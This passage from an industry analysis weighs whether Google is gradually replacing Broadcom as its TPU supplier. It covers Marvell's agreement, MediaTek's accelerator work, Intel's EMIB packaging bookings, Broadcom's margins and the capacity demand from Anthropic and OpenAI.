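Broadcom also fills that role for other companies. Tan expects Anthropic to be its largest accelerator customer in both 2027 and 2028 and OpenAI to be second in 2028, which would put Google third at best that year. He also says demand for 2027 exceeds what Broadcom can supply. Google has an interest in Anthropic's success and, according to 郑, plans to invest up to $40 billion in the company, but it has no such interest in OpenAI. Unless its contract guarantees a fixed quantity, Google could find itself competing with OpenAI for Broadcom's chips.

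Intel offers a way to avoid the queue. James reports that Google has booked Intel to package more than 3 million TPUs in 2028. Intel's method, called EMIB, connects the dies with small silicon bridges set into the substrate, while CoWoS puts a whole layer of wiring underneath them. James calls it the only credible second source. If Google made the booking itself, as the report implies, it would control that capacity and could assign it to whichever partner's chip was ready.

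The plan still has to work in production. In June, the memory maker SK hynix was still testing its HBM with EMIB, and in October MediaTek's management faced questions about EMIB yields, the proportion of packages that work. A faulty package is expensive because the compute die and memory inside it may be lost too. Saleem also reported that Intel would package Humufish, one of the TPUs linked to MediaTek, so a problem at Intel could delay chips meant to make Google less dependent on Broadcom.

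Marvell's value as an additional supplier is limited because it depends on TSMC for much of its advanced work. Its chips could use up some of the capacity that Google's other TPUs need. The exceptions would be a chip made at Intel, like the network chip that FUNDA described, or one that doesn't need CoWoS, as Morgan Stanley expects of Frozen v2.

### Is Google replacing Broadcom step by step?

The argument that Google is gradually replacing Broadcom is that nearly every change since 2022 has moved in that direction. Google planned a chip with Marvell, discussed dropping Broadcom, gave MediaTek one of its two eighth-generation TPUs, took over the compute die and memory purchasing for some chips, reportedly booked its own packaging at Intel, and then signed a broad agreement with Marvell. A company that wanted to leave Broadcom without risking a shortage would proceed in this order, starting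 with the parts it could replace most safely.

Investors took seriously the idea that Google was becoming less dependent on Broadcom. Broadcom's shares fell by 4.61% on 19 August, when Marvell disclosed its agreement, according to 郑. At CRN's early-September share price of about $360, a fall of that size comes to roughly $85 billion, more than four times what Marvell's shareholders gained. That looks excessive for an agreement that doesn't commit Google to buy anything, though other news may have contributed.

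The April agreement is the main evidence against this reading. A customer planning to leave would normally sign short contracts, but Google agreed to have Broadcom develop future TPUs. Google may have had little choice, since no other company could supply enough chips in 2027. But if Broadcom is already developing the TPUs that Google will buy in 2028 and 2029, as Tan says, a complete break before 2030 is unlikely.

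Gradual replacement is a better description if it means that Broadcom's role shrinks with each generation, with no fixed end. The clearest evidence for a full exit would be a new generation in which Broadcom supplied no main TPU, or a fall in its TPU sales to Google while Google's total purchases grew. Neither has happened yet.

### Is Marvell adding chips around a core that Broadcom keeps?

Four of the five kinds of chip on Marvell's list support an accelerator rather than replace one, while Broadcom has a contract for the TPUs themselves. William Kerwin, a Morningstar analyst quoted by 郑, called the agreement a huge win for Marvell but said it was mainly a way for Google to expand supply, not to replace Broadcom.

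This is probably right about most of Marvell's work, but not about the inference accelerator. A chip like Nvidia's LPU might let Google produce the same number of answers with fewer TPUs, so a large order could reduce Broadcom's sales even if Google called the chip a helper.

The reading is less convincing about the core, because Broadcom is no longer the only company working on it. Saleem presents the reported Marvell network chip as a way to reduce delays for a TPU that Google is building with MediaTek. If so, Marvell's chip would supplement MediaTek's core, and Broadcom might have no part in either.

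Some of the supporting chips may also overlap with Broadcom's business. Broadcom's supply agreement covers networking "and other components" for Google's racks, and Marvell's list includes network interface controllers. Neither company has said which parts Google will buy from each. Broadcom could keep all of its current TPU business and still lose some sales of the surrounding equipment.

### Is Google looking for a better price?

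Google has reasons to want an alternative to Broadcom. Their 2023 dispute was reportedly about price, Broadcom earns a high margin, and MediaTek's costs are reportedly lower. If Google spent $30 billion a year with Broadcom, a 5% discount would save it $1.5 billion. That could pay for designing several chips with other companies, even if Google never bought many of them.

The timing weakens the simplest version of this argument. Google had already signed with Broadcom when the first reports of its talks with Marvell came out, and a rival offer helps a buyer most before signing. But Broadcom may have known about the talks long before reporters did, and the April agreement may leave the prices of later chip generations open.

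Broadcom's profit margins don't show whether Google has become less dependent on it. Gross margin in its chip division was about 70% in the quarter to early May and about 67% in the next. (The September transcript has 76%, but operating costs of 6% and an operating margin of 61% add up to 67%, so the digits were probably swapped.) A price cut for Google would lower the margin, but so would selling more accelerators and fewer networking chips, which is Broadcom's explanation. Outsiders also can't work out Google's price from Broadcom's sales, because they are growing too fast and to too many customers.

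Google's other orders are too large to be only a negotiating tactic. MediaTek expects $2.5 billion from its first accelerator in a single quarter, and Marvell says some of the custom programs covered by the warrant are already in execution. Price could still be a motive, since a supplier that is already shipping is a much more credible threat than one that is only in talks. Google could want lower prices, more chips and less reliance on one company, and the same orders would serve all three purposes.

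It is unclear how much bargaining power Google has gained, because Broadcom also needs Google less than it used to. Futurum's *Broadcom Q3 FY 2026* concludes that Broadcom's custom chip business now depends less on a single TPU relationship, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta are also large customers. As long as demand exceeds supply, Broadcom can offer them any capacity that Google gives up.

If Anthropic or OpenAI grew more slowly than planned, or lenders became less willing to finance their chip purchases, Broadcom would have spare capacity and much more reason to offer Google a lower price. Broadcom has arranged outside financing with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone so that both companies can afford the chips, beginning with $35 billion for one gigawatt of Anthropic's capacity.
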